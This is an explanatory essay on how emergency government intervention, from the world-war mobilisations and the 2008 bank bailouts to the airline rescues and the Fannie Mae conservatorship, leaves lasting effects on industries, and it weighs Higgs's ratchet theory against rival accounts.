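# How Emergency State Intervention Reshapes the Industries It Rescues

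## The three episodes and the terms used to compare them

An emergency intervention is a measure that a government takes toward an industry because of a crisis, outside its ordinary way of dealing with that industry. The state may take over a railway, tell a steel mill whose orders to fill first, buy a bank's shares or promise to repay an airline's lenders. Some of these measures disappear when the crisis ends, while others have lasting effects. Scholars disagree about how large those effects are and whether the emergency or older causes produced them.

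Three episodes in American history cover most of what states do in an emergency: the mobilisations for the two world wars, the bank bailouts of 2008, and the airline rescues of 2001 and 2020. Governments also took emergency measures on AI models in 2026, but those are too recent to show what will last, so the older cases have to serve as a guide.

### The episodes in brief

The United States fought in the First World War for nineteen months, from April 1917 to November 1918, and entered with an army of 200,000. According to the economic historian Hugh Rockoff, the Wilson administration doubted that the market could equip millions of soldiers quickly or without profiteering. In July 1917 it set up the War Industries Board to steer production. In December it took over the railways, which were so congested that coal and war goods could not get through. Rockoff cites an estimate that the whole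 war cost about $32 billion, or 46 percent of a year's national product.

The second mobilisation was far larger. Defence spending rose from under 2 percent of GDP in 1940 to 37 percent in 1945, according to Christopher Tassava's history of the war economy, and the war cost $304 billion. Officials worried that manufacturers would not switch to weapons in time, and many executives did hold back, fearing that rivals still making consumer goods would take their customers. President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942, after several weaker bodies had failed. It directed $185 billion worth of output, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and was dissolved on 3 November 1945.

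In 2008 officials feared a chain of financial failures. House prices had fallen, mortgage borrowers were defaulting, and lenders could no longer tell which institutions were sound. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September after the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, declined to put public money into it. The Federal Reserve did lend to the insurer AIG, initially up to $85 billion. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke (2008), told the Senate on 23 September that a disorderly failure of AIG "would have severely threatened global financial stability". Ten days later Congress authorised $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP. The FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, also guaranteed more than $600 billion of debt that financial firms issued.

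The Treasury paid out $444 billion through TARP and recovered its last investment in September 2023. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) puts the final cost at $31 billion. The losses came from homeowner relief and the support for carmakers and AIG. Support for financial institutions as a group still made $9 billion, including the loss on AIG.

The airlines' first rescue followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Aviation Assistance* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, attributes the industry's losses to the government's closure of the country's airspace and to passengers' fear of flying once it reopened. Eleven days after the attacks, Congress provided $5 billion in compensation and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees through the *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001). The act's declared purpose was to preserve "the continued viability"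 of the air transport system. The airlines used nearly $7 billion in grants and guaranteed loans, less than half of the amount available, according to *Evaluating Assistance to the Airlines*, a review by the American Action Forum, a think tank.

In April 2020, a month into the COVID-19 lockdowns, American airlines carried 96 percent fewer passengers than a year before. Lawmakers feared widespread layoffs and bankruptcies. They passed three laws that set aside $63 billion for airline payrolls, of which the Treasury distributed $59 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026). A separate programme could lend up to $46 billion to airlines and to firms important for national security, but it lent less than $3 billion.

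### Rescue and mobilisation

The wars and the bailouts differ first in the condition of the firms. A rescue is an emergency intervention that saves firms from failure. A mobilisation directs healthy firms to serve a public purpose, usually war.

The companies in the three episodes differed in how much they needed the government's help. AIG had no other source of rescue in September 2008, so it accepted an interest rate above 11 percent, gave the government rights equal to 79.9 percent of its shares and lost its chief executive. The carmakers of 1940 were in no such trouble, and they turned down a union leader's proposal that they convert to building aircraft. The large airlines of 2020 were in between. They badly needed cash, but they already had the payroll grants and some could still borrow privately, which partly explains why so few took the Treasury's loans on its strict terms.

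It still makes sense to study rescues and mobilisations together. In both, officials who know little about an industry have to make decisions for it in a hurry, and somebody has to decide afterwards what to undo. Some interventions also have features of both. When President Wilson seized the railways, he asked Congress to pay their owners a sum equal to their average net operating income over the previous three years (Financial History, 2024), which was a better offer than many bank shareholders got in 2008. Both airline rescues came with something close to a production order, since the government could require carriers that took the money to keep serving towns they might have dropped. About 95 percent of the loans that the Treasury made in 2020 to firms critical to national security went to a single haulage company, Yellow, which went bankrupt three years later. It is hard to say whether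 that lending was a rescue or a mobilisation.

Wartime intervention and rescues end at different speeds, which matters when measuring what remains. When a war ends, the state stops buying and its controls lose their purpose; most of the First World War agencies wound up their work at once. A rescue leaves the government holding loans and shares that take years to settle. TARP took fifteen years to close, and more than half of the debt that airlines issued in return for payroll aid was still outstanding in April 2026. These delays are mostly bookkeeping and do not by themselves mean that the state kept any power over the industry.

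### Six forms of intervention

The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Government Interventions in Response to the Financial Crisis* groups the 2008 programmes by purpose, such as making it easier for financial firms to get cash or supplying them with capital. These categories suit a bank panic but work badly for a war. Grouping interventions by what the state does to the firm covers both.

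- Running firms. The state takes over management. It ran the railways for 26 months from December 1917. In 2008 it put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two firms that support the mortgage market, into conservatorship, which is legal control by a government agency while private shareholders still exist.
- Ordering production. The state tells private managers what to make, or for whom. The usual instrument is the priority order, a legal command that a firm fill a government order before its other orders. Under the War Industries Board, manufacturers had to fill contracts rated AA before those rated A, and so on down.
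- Taking shares. The state becomes a part-owner, as with AIG, or takes a warrant, which is a right to buy a firm's shares later at a price fixed now. A warrant is worth something only if the firm recovers, so the taxpayer gains when the shareholders do.
- Setting conditions. The firm keeps its managers and owners but accepts rules. Airlines that wanted a loan guarantee in 2001 had to freeze the pay of most employees who had earned over $300,000 the year before. In 2020 they had to agree not to lay off workers, pay dividends or buy back their own shares for a time.
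- Guaranteeing debts. The state promises lenders that it will pay if the firm does not. Nothing leaves the Treasury on the day of the promise, which makes this form look cheap.
- Creating supervisors. The state sets up a new body to watch or direct the industry. For the 2001 loan guarantees Congress created the Air Transportation Stabilization Board, on which the heads of the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, or their delegates, had votes.

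The list does not include grants and loans as separate forms, although they account for most of the money. Once a firm has spent a grant, little remains except the attached terms. The forms also occur together. The loan to AIG came with a share stake, a change of chief executive and a government veto over dividends.

### What can remain

A legacy is whatever is still in place after the crisis ends. There are four kinds, and some are harder to find than others.

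The plainest thing an emergency can leave behind is a law. New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War, and the economist Robert Higgs, in *Government Growth*, cites them as an example of wartime power that stayed in the statute books. Higgs is best known for the ratchet, the claim that state power rises in a crisis and falls only partway back afterwards.

An agency is almost as easy to identify, since it has a building and a budget. Higgs's clearest example is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator of American stock markets, which was created during the Great Depression, between the two world wars. The wartime agencies were less durable. The War Industries Board lasted sixteen months, and when the War Production Board closed, a successor took over only its remaining work.

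An expectation is a belief about what the state will do next time. The news site Semafor stated one bluntly when it wrote of banks and airlines that "we'll continue to save them". No law promises this, but creditors who believe it hold what economists call an implicit guarantee, and they may lend at lower interest rates and watch the borrower less closely than they otherwise would. The Congressional Budget Office thinks the 2020 aid might have had this effect on airlines, by weakening their reasons to prepare for the next shock. Its caution seems right, because expectations aren't recorded anywhere and can at best be inferred from prices.

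The fourth kind is a changed market, with different firms, different customers or a different way of making money. Tassava writes that by 1945 American aerospace and electronics relied heavily on defence work, and atomic energy depended on it completely. This dependence could persist without officials staying in charge.

Some legacies fit the scheme less neatly. Rockoff suggests that the most important economic legacy of the First World War may have been the idea that federal agencies could manage an economy well. The idea had little effect in the 1920s, but during the Depression the National Industrial Recovery Act drew on what Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street investor, had worked out as head of the War Industries Board. This legacy is probably best counted as an expectation, held by voters and officials rather than creditors. A search for it in 1925 would have found very little, so a lack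 of early evidence does not rule out a later effect.

### The missing comparison

An intervention has left a legacy if the industry looks different from how it would have looked without the intervention. A change after the crisis isn't enough to prove this, since industries change all the time. Legacies are hard to prove because nobody can observe what the industry would have looked like without the intervention. Researchers call this the counterfactual, and they have to estimate it.

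American heavy industry in the First World War shows how hard it can be to judge what an intervention achieved. Industrial production in 1918 was 39 percent above its 1916 level, the war was won, and Baruch came out of it with a great reputation. But Rockoff's monthly figures show that the country had built up its capacity in steel and other basic materials while it was still neutral and supplying Britain and France. After it entered the war, its firms more or less held that output steady and concentrated on turning the materials into munitions. Most of the rise in industrial production had happened by 1917, and the index gained only another 5 percent or so in 1918, the year Baruch took over and brought in the priority system. Munitions output did climb steeply in the last months of the war, but according to a column on the economics site VoxEU, separating the effect of Baruch's policies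 from that of projects started earlier would be "difficult if not impossible". The administrators' own accounts are not much help either, because they sometimes exaggerated their influence over the economy, a finding by the historian Robert Cuff reported in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

The effects of an intervention are hard to separate from trends already under way and from the crisis itself, which strikes at the same time and also changes the industry. Airline employment fell by 17 percent over 2020, while air travel at the end of the year was still down by more than half. The payroll money may not explain the whole gap. The Congressional Budget Office concludes that the aid helped to stabilise employment, but it also lists what the airlines could have done without it. Several raised a total of over $50 billion from private lenders. The large ones could have renegotiated their debts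 under Chapter 11, the kind of American bankruptcy in which a firm keeps operating, as many had before, although not all at once. There is also no control group of large airlines that went without the grants, because American, Delta, United and Southwest all took them.

Congress ran into the same difficulty in 2001, when it had to define a loss from the attacks. It excluded losses that an airline would have suffered without the attacks, and left the president to determine which losses those were. That counterfactual judgement is easy to dispute, which may be why Congress added a cap based on seat capacity, which could be counted. A passenger airline could receive no more than $4.5 billion multiplied by its share of the industry's seat capacity in August 2001. A carrier with a tenth of the seats could get at most $450 million, however large its losses.

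Historians have no such cap. They can extend the trend from before the crisis, or compare the industry with the same one in a country that intervened differently, but each method needs an assumption that someone will dispute. Extending the trend is risky because, as Higgs points out, the trend shapes how a crisis unfolds and the crisis alters the trend that follows. A single trend line drawn through a whole century therefore already includes part of the effect of crises, and counting only the rises above the line misses that part.

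## The ratchet theory and its rivals

Governments grew before, between and after the great crises, so it is hard to tell how much the crises added. In seventeen rich countries, public spending rose from an average of about 13 percent of GDP in 1913 to nearly 46 percent in 1996, according to Higgs's Econlib encyclopedia entry. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), Higgs rejects any single explanation for the growth of government. He accepts, for instance, that modern defence is expensive and that the state took over some of the social work of families and churches. He uses the ratchet to explain how the two world wars and the Depression enlarged the American government's authority over the economy.

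### How the ratchet works

Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, divides an episode into five stages: normal growth, sudden expansion, a plateau, retrenchment and normal growth again. Here too the comparison is with the counterfactual, so a ratchet exists only if government is larger after the retrenchment than it would have been without the crisis. If government stands at 100 on some ideal index and grows by 3 percent a year, it will reach 134 after ten quiet years. If instead a war pushes it up to 200 and peace brings it back to 120, there is no ratchet, even though government has grown, but there is one if it falls only to 150. The gap must also last, so the episode doesn't count as a ratchet if slower growth afterwards brings government back to the path it would have followed without the crisis.

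The expansion begins when citizens in an emergency demand that the government act at once. Few of them know enough to judge its plans. They put up with less debate than usual, which leaves officials freer to follow their own preferences. Higgs quotes the lawyer Felix Frankfurter, who complained in 1932 that people treated any plea for deliberation as obstruction.

Higgs also explains why officials take new powers when they could simply spend more. A government that needs soldiers can raise taxes and offer wages high enough to attract them. But Higgs argues that the tax bill would show voters what the policy costs, and they might turn against it. Conscription, price controls and priority orders move part of the cost onto people who cannot easily add it up. He cites the Adamson Act of 1916, which Congress passed to prevent a national rail strike. The act in effect raised train crews' pay and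 left the railway companies to fund it. A dissenting Supreme Court justice observed that Congress could perhaps have paid the crews with public money.

The hidden-cost argument is the most original part of the theory. It is also the hardest to prove, because officials may have imposed the same controls out of a sincere belief that markets would work too slowly, as many in Wilson's administration thought in 1917. Higgs suggests searching the archives for signs that anyone considered paying the full price.

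The state only partly retreats after a crisis. Many scholars attribute this to agencies and their clients, who resist closure. Higgs accepts this but thinks it leaves too much out, since agencies' self-interest cannot explain why judges read the Constitution differently. He puts more weight on changed beliefs. While controls are in force, officials get better at running them, and some people build careers on them. Citizens notice that elections still take place and newspapers stay in private hands, so they find the direst warnings about state control less credible. The next similar proposal then meets less resistance.

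The change persists through legal precedent. The Supreme Court upheld the Adamson Act by five votes to four, and in 1934 relied on that ruling when it allowed Minnesota to suspend mortgage foreclosures. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency. President Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the banks on 6 March 1933, the first step in taking the country off the gold standard. Wilson's War Labor Board recognised workers' right to organise without employer interference, and Congress wrote almost identical provisions into the labour laws of 1933 and 1935.

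These chains are good evidence that politicians in the 1930s reused wartime tools, but weaker evidence that the existence of those tools caused the policy. With a quarter of the workforce unemployed, Roosevelt would probably have found some legal basis for closing the banks, and Congress might have passed a labour law without a wartime model.

### Size, scope and power

Higgs separates three things that people tend to call "big government". Size is what the state spends, taxes or employs. Scope is the number of matters it tries to control, and power is its ability to apply force effectively. These often diverge for years. The Social Security Act of 1935 widened the scope of the federal government immediately but had no major effect on spending for two decades. When the United States ended conscription in 1973, it had to pay soldiers more, so the government became larger by the usual measure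 just as it gave up one of its strongest powers.

Robert Higgs's ratchet theory is mainly about growth in the scope of government, such as when a government emerges from a war with authority over wages, rents or credit that it did not have before. A war that doubles military spending for four years and then ends needs no ratchet to explain it, because defence was always the government's job. This focus on scope also makes the theory better suited than most to bailouts and production orders, where the terms may matter more than the sums of money.

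### Displacement and path dependence

The British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had already noticed in 1961 that wars seemed to raise public spending permanently. In their account, as summarised in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2010), British spending formed a series of plateaus with wartime peaks between them. Peacock and Wiseman argued that peacetime governments want to spend more than voters will let them raise in tax. War makes people accept taxes they would have refused before, and some of that tolerance survives the war, so governments can pay for programmes they already wanted. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect.

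Peacock and Wiseman's displacement effect predicts a lasting rise in government spending, while Higgs's ratchet predicts a lasting rise in government power. A government could spend the extra revenue on schools and hold no new power over industry, which would be displacement without much of a ratchet. It could also cut spending back to its old path but keep the power to direct production, which would fit Higgs's theory but not Peacock and Wiseman's.

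The political scientist Paul Pierson's explanation of why policies persist does not depend on a crisis. In his account of path dependence, each step along a course makes it harder to switch to another, because people have paid the set-up costs, learned the rules and made plans around them. State pensions are the standard example. When today's workers pay for today's pensioners, moving to private savings would force one generation to pay for both its elders' pensions and its own. Higgs also calls the growth of government path dependent, but he means that it depends on what people came to believe after living through a crisis. For Pierson, a measure can survive because it is hard to undo, even if nobody believes in it any longer.

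Pierson and Higgs therefore differ on how a measure's chances of survival change over time. If Pierson is right, a measure that survives its first years of peace becomes safer each year after that. Higgs expects the losses to come during the retrenchment and says less about what happens to any particular measure later.

### The regulatory sine curve

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks financial rules become more vulnerable after a crisis. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) describes a cycle in which Congress passes a reform, regulators carry it out half-heartedly, enforcement weakens and legislators finally cut the law back. He calls this the regulatory sine curve.

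The mechanism comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, well-funded groups beat large, scattered ones in politics. Each of millions of investors has little reason to lobby, whereas a bank may have a great deal at stake. A crash temporarily reverses this advantage, because an ambitious politician can then make a career by organising angry voters. Once the anger fades, the banks regain their advantage. Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, are especially vulnerable. Even the groups that normally speak for investors may oppose these rules, because they tend to make loans scarcer.

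Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traces the pattern back to 1720, when shares in Britain's South Sea Company collapsed and Parliament banned companies without a royal charter. The ban lasted until the railways needed to raise huge amounts of capital. The American laws that followed the crash of 1929 stood almost untouched for about fifty years, while the bank rules passed after 2008 began to be loosened within a few years. A cycle that can last from a few years to a century is hard to refute, and Coffee has to explain the differences case by case. He suggests that the villains of 1929 were more vivid, and that banks after 2008 could promise easier credit in return for lighter rules. He also notes that the European Union had been slower than the United States both to reform and to retreat. No single party or election can take control of Brussels, so a lobby has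 to win over more than one national leader.

Coffee and Higgs disagree less than they seem to. Coffee concedes that the American rules still in place in 2018 were better than those before the crisis, so the retreat was only partial, as Higgs would expect. They differ mostly because they study different measures. Whatever the crisis, it seems reasonable to expect measures like capital requirements to erode, because they cost banks money and benefit a public that barely notices them, and measures like rent control and union rights to last, because their beneficiaries know exactly what they would lose.

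### Growth without war

In *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?* (2021), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that crises caused most of the growth of government. He points to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet built one of the largest governments in the rich world. He adds that many Western governments were already growing before 1914 and grew strongly in the 1970s, after a calm and prosperous decade. The figures Higgs himself gives on Econlib help Cowen's case.

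| Government spending, % of GDP | Sweden | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| 1920 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 12.1 |
| 1937 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 19.7 |
| 1960 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 27.0 |
| 1980 | 60.1 | 43.0 | 31.4 |
| 1996 | 64.1 | 43.0 | 32.4 |

Between 1913 and 1920 the British share doubled and the Swedish share barely moved, which suggests the war mattered to Britain. But Sweden had almost caught up by 1960, and its largest increase came in the following twenty years of peace.

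Cowen's own explanation is that large governments were not feasible before the late nineteenth century. Officials needed railways, telephones and organised records to collect taxes and pay benefits across a whole country; the British government began keeping its papers in files only in 1868. Private companies expanded at about the same time. United States Steel, formed in 1901, employed 168,000 people, and no war had created it. Cowen's explanation accounts for the smaller ratchets left by earlier wars, which Higgs's theory has trouble explaining. It does little to explain which powers a government acquired or why it acquired them in a particular year. Cowen presents technology as a partial cause and agrees that wars and crises played an important role.

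The Swedish example is also less clear-cut than it seems. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2014), had abandoned Higgs's theory because of Sweden but reconsidered after looking at its budget. Although Sweden was neutral in the Second World War, it still faced an emergency, and its public spending jumped by 25 percentage points of national product, against 35 in the United States. Cowen replied that the jump had not moved Sweden off its long-run trend, and Caplan answered that the trend had changed in the 1930s and that some of the wartime rise remained. The economist Gordon Tullock (1995), in an essay also titled *Government Growth*, likewise places Sweden's break in the 1930s, although his series covers only central government. The dispute depends on where the trend line starts, which one country's budget can't settle.

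### Samuels and the problem of the baseline

Cowen accepts that government grew but disputes the cause. Warren Samuels, an economist who studied how law shapes markets, questioned what Higgs was counting. He argued that Higgs saw the law and the economy through a particular ideology, misjudged how far command and control already extended, and neglected other explanations of the same events.

The objection is serious because property and contract exist through enforcement by courts and police. In 1910 a judge could order strikers back to work, and in 1935 Congress protected workers' right to organise. Higgs counts the 1935 law as an extension of state power over the economy, but the state was using force in both years, first in favour of employers and then in favour of workers. On this view, a crisis often replaces one set of legal commands with another, and this looks like a ratchet only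 to someone who takes the earlier set as natural.

Higgs can reply that some emergency powers did add to the state's role. Before the First World War, no federal body told manufacturers whose orders to fill first. The criticism is stronger for labour law and rent control, where the state was already deciding disputes between the same two parties. It also applies to rescues, because bankruptcy law is itself a government procedure. An airline that avoids bankruptcy through a bailout has replaced one form of state involvement with another.

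### The statistical tests

Durevall and Henrekson tested the ratchet theory against Wagner's law, a nineteenth-century German economist's claim that the state takes a growing share of income as a country gets richer. They used annual data for Sweden from 1800 to 2006 and for the United Kingdom from 1830 to 2006. Wagner's law fit the data poorly. For every 1 percent rise in British income per head, the spending share fell by 1.36 percent before the 1860s, rose by 0.86 percent between 1864 and 1913, and hardly changed after 1973.

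To test the ratchet theory, Durevall and Henrekson separated years in which income per head was above its trend from years in which it was below. A ratchet requires the spending share to rise more in the bad years than it falls in the good ones. They found no significant asymmetry in Sweden in any period, and spending there fell after its peaks in 1982 and 1993, both connected with economic crises. Britain showed an asymmetry between the wars, in a small sample, and again after 1948. The later one could account for about 70 percent of the rise in the British spending share between 1948 and 1984, but it came from fast spending growth in good years, which is not how a crisis ratchet works. They conclude that the ratchet is not a general cause of the growth of public spending.

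That is a fair verdict on recessions but a weak test of Higgs's theory. They left 1914 to 1919 out of their estimates and, where necessary, neutralised the exceptional years of the Second World War, so the regressions exclude much of what the theory is meant to explain. For the wars they relied on graphs. Their British series stayed higher after the First World War, but after the Second it did so only if one ignores the existing upward trend. Their Swedish series also stepped up after the First World War, unlike the figures in the table above, so the result also depends on the choice of data.

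They also discuss a 1998 study by Goff of American spending from 1889 to 1995, which supported the ratchet theory. Goff found that increases in spending persisted, particularly after 1930. They object that persistence alone does not make government grow, because cuts may persist as well. The increases also have to be larger or more frequent than the cuts.

The most precise estimate concerns ordinary business cycles. In *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2001) studied 22 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1975 to 1998. When growth was one percentage point below a country's average, the ratio of central government spending to GDP rose by 1.77 percent. When growth was one point above average, the ratio fell by only 0.74 percent. One year of each left the ratio about 1 percent higher, or roughly a third of a percentage point for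 a government spending 36 percent of GDP.

The effect eventually stops growing because high spending creates pressure to cut. Hercowitz and Strawczynski put the long-run total at about 2 percent of GDP. Average spending in these countries rose by 8.5 percentage points between 1974 and 1998, so the cycle explains about a quarter of the increase. They found no sign that weak governments ratcheted more. When they estimated the effect country by country, it was positive in 16 of the 22 but statistically significant in only three, so the evidence is stronger for the group than for any one country.

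*Crises and government* (2018) comes closer to Higgs's question because it measures both the scope and the size of government five and ten years after a crisis. Government was larger five years after a currency crisis, in which a country's money suddenly loses value, and larger still after ten, whereas a temporary increase would have shrunk by then. However, badly governed countries may be prone both to currency crises and to expanding governments, which makes it difficult to tell whether the crises caused the growth. Currency crises are also very different from bank bailouts and wars.

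Together, the tests support a modest ratchet in spending in some countries and periods. None supports the idea that crises account for most of the growth of government.

### Powers that cost nothing

In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complains that other economists keep testing a theory of spending that he never proposed. He has a point, because spending data for a given year leave out legal powers that the government had but did not use. The currency clause of the Trading with the Enemy Act would have barely shown up in any budget of the 1920s, but in March 1933 the government used it to close every bank in the country.

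Government spending as a share of GDP can mislead even about the size of government. As Higgs notes, government spending is also part of GDP, so it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the state buys 20 units out of a national output of 100, its share is 20 percent. If it buys 20 more while private output stays the same, its share becomes 40 out of 120, or 33 percent. Doubling its purchases has raised its share by only two-thirds.

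Some legacies have even less to do with budgets. Higgs cites a biography of Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war from 1940 to 1945, which describes how war service gave a generation of lawyers and academics lasting contacts and a taste for power. Many of them later ran American foreign policy.

This defence could make the theory hard to disprove, since it doesn't treat falling expenditure as evidence against it. Researchers can address this by counting events in the legal record, such as Congress repealing an emergency statute or officials using it again. Higgs similarly proposes tracing how often judges cited the Minnesota ruling. The ratchet theory would fail in the case of a power that left the statute book and was never invoked again by any court or official.

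### The persistence checklist

None of these works gives a rule for predicting which measures will last, but they suggest four questions. These form the persistence checklist, a provisional test that nobody has yet tried on a large sample.

- Who administers it? An office with its own staff and budget can plead for its survival, and each year of operation adds to the knowledge that closing it would waste. This draws on the work on agencies that Higgs accepts in part, and on Pierson.
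- Who gains from keeping it? Olson's logic, which Coffee applies to banks, favours measures whose beneficiaries are few and organised. A measure that protects everyone slightly and costs a few firms a lot is in danger once the public loses interest.
- Does its legal basis expire? With a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date, supporters have to win a vote to keep it. Without one, opponents have to win a vote to remove it.
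- How visible is its cost? Higgs's hidden-cost argument concerns the start of a crisis, but it should apply afterwards as well. Voters are more likely to attack an annual appropriation than a guarantee or a control whose cost never appears in a budget.

The checklist's questions can give conflicting answers, and it has no rule for weighing them. The 1917 currency clause had no obvious lobby in peacetime, which should have made it less likely to survive. But keeping it took no money or effort, and it was still law fourteen years after the armistice. The checklist also works better for laws and agencies, which have administrators and legal texts, than for legacies such as a creditor's belief in the next bailout, which has neither. For expectations and changed markets, only the questions about gains and costs are of much use.

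## When the state runs the firms itself

Of the six forms of intervention, running a firm gives officials the most power, but how long they keep it varies. The US government handed the railways back after 26 months, while in December 2026 it was still running Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, more than 18 years after taking them over. The persistence checklist should help explain the difference.

### Control, ownership and regulation

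Operating control is the authority to make the decisions that a firm's directors and managers would otherwise make, such as what to charge, what to buy and whom to dismiss. An owner has a claim on the firm's profits and on the proceeds if it is sold. A regulator limits what managers may decide, for example by capping railway fares, but lets them make the decisions within those limits. An official who draws up the railway's timetable is exercising operating control.

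A government can hold one of these powers without the others. The US government controlled the railways in 1918 while private shareholders still owned them, and in 2009 it became the majority owner of General Motors but largely left the managers to run the company.

The state can control a firm without having officials do the work themselves. In 1918 the government replaced the railway presidents with federal managers, many of them from the same companies. Fannie Mae still has a board and about 7,000 employees. According to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, they now answer to a conservator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which holds all the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers. The FHFA elects the directors, who owe their duties to it alone, and it can withdraw the board's authority at any time, while common shareholders cannot vote.

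### The railways under federal management

The government was partly responsible for the rail congestion of late 1917. Several agencies could attach priority tags to freight, and on some of the Pennsylvania Railroad's lines about 85 percent of the traffic had one, so the tags no longer distinguished urgent freight from the rest. Loaded cars stood at the Atlantic ports because there were too few ships to take the cargo. The railroad companies had tried to coordinate through a voluntary committee, but federal law forbade them to pool traffic or earnings. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated their rates, had also refused most of the rate increase they wanted to cover rising costs.

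Wilson acted under a clause in a 1916 army spending law that let the president take over transport in wartime. He put the Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of the new United States Railroad Administration. In the Federal Control Act of March 1918, Congress granted the payment Wilson had asked for, a yearly rent equal to each railway's average annual earnings over the three years to June 1917. A railway that had earned $10 million, $12 million and $14 million in those years received $12 million a year, regardless of what the government made from running it. Business had been unusually good in two of the three years, so the owners did well.

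McAdoo ran the lines as one system. He sent freight by the shortest route regardless of who owned the track, shared cars and locomotives among the lines, and cut duplicate passenger trains. He also raised wages, and in June 1918 he raised freight rates by about a quarter. Costs rose faster than revenue. Because the rent was fixed, the Treasury bore the difference, which came to more than $1 billion over the 26 months. The congestion cleared in 1918, although the end of a severe winter must have helped.

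### The Plumb Plan and the Transportation Act of 1920

In December 1918, a month after the armistice, McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control for five years to test a unified system in peacetime. Congress did not act. The railway unions, which had gained higher pay and an eight-hour day, wanted the lines to stay public permanently. Their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, drew up a plan for the government to buy the railways with bonds and lease them to a single public corporation. The president, the managers and the workers would each choose five of its fifteen directors. The government and the employees would share any surplus equally, and if the government's half grew large enough, rates would automatically fall.

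Supporters argued that a government could borrow more cheaply than a railway company, so passengers and shippers would stop paying for private profit. Opponents called the plan a Soviet import, which was an effective charge amid the mass strikes and fear of revolution of 1919. The price was also a serious obstacle. In 1920 the Interstate Commerce Commission provisionally valued the railways at $18.9 billion, when the entire federal debt was about $25 billion. Republicans, who had won both houses of Congress in November 1918, had no interest in the plan, and its bill never reached a vote.

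Wilson did not say what should replace federal control, but he announced that he would return the railroads whether or not Congress had legislated. He eventually fixed the date at 1 March 1920, and Congress passed the Transportation Act in the last days of February. The act guaranteed the companies' income for another six months, lent them money, and greatly enlarged the Interstate Commerce Commission's powers.

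- Rates. The Commission could already cap rates. It could now set minimum rates as well, and it had to aim for rates that would give the railways as a group a fair return, initially 5.5 to 6 percent on the value of their property.
- Excess profits. A railway that earned more than 6 percent had to give half of the excess to a fund for lending to weaker lines. A company with property worth $100 million and earnings of $8 million would therefore surrender $1 million.
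- Mergers. The Commission had to draw up a plan for combining the railways into a limited number of systems, and it gained a veto over mergers.
- Investment. Companies needed permission to issue shares, build new lines or abandon old ones.
- Labour. A new Railroad Labor Board, with members from the companies, the unions and the public, heard disputes over pay.

Congress repealed the profit-sharing rule in 1933, and the merger plan never produced the systems it described. But the Commission kept detailed authority over rates until Congress loosened it in 1980, long after federal control had ended.

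How much of that the war caused is debatable. The Commission had been able to cap rates since 1906, and Congress had begun a general inquiry into railway regulation in 1916, before the United States entered the war. More regulation was probably coming anyway, and the takeover seems to have had more influence on its content than on whether it came. Congress had seen rival lines work better as one network, and had seen the effects of rates lagging behind costs. Britain also put its railways under state control, in 1914, then returned them in 1921 and passed a law that merged about 120 companies into four. Higgs's ratchet fits the American case well, since the state gave up control but kept far more power over rates and investment than it had before the war.

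### Conservatorship and the Treasury's terms

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders, bundles them into bonds and, for a fee, promises to pay the bondholders if the borrowers do not. Freddie Mac does much the same. The two have long funded about half of all American single-family mortgages, according to *When Will Government Control of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae End?* (2022) by Donald Layton, who ran Freddie Mac from 2012 to 2019.

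Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had little capital behind a very large bet on house prices. The FCIC's *The Takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, a chapter from the official inquiry into the crisis, describes Fannie Mae executives who saw their competitors' retreat as a chance to charge higher fees. Then defaults rose. The firms' shares fell from between $25 and $30 in April 2008 to under $10 in mid-July, according to the Dallas Fed's *After the bust, the long road to housing finance reform*, and holders of their debt pressed the government to clarify its position. At the end of July Congress created FHFA and gave it the power to take over the firms, which it did on 7 September.

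Congress allowed the Treasury to buy the firms' securities only until the end of 2009. But the Treasury's September 2008 agreements with the firms had no end date, so they remained in force after that. Under its agreement, Fannie Mae can draw cash whenever its debts exceed its assets. In return, the Treasury received preferred shares, which rank ahead of all other shares and carried an annual dividend of 10 percent on whatever the firm had drawn. It also received a warrant to buy 79.9 percent of the common shares at a thousandth of a cent each.

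By 2012 Fannie Mae owed the Treasury about $11.7 billion a year in dividends on some $117 billion of preferred stock. In a year when it earned less than that, it had to borrow from the Treasury to pay the dividend, and the new borrowing raised the next one. In August 2012 the Treasury and FHFA replaced the fixed rate with what became known as the profit sweep. Starting in 2013, each firm had to pay the Treasury its entire net worth above a small reserve every quarter, and the reserve was due to shrink to zero by 2018. The firms would no longer owe a dividend when they earned nothing, but they could keep almost none of their profits.

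The firms then did very well, partly because returning to profit allowed them to restore tax assets they had written off. They paid about $200 billion between 2013 and 2016. The Supreme Court later noted that this was at least $124 billion more than the old formula would have required.

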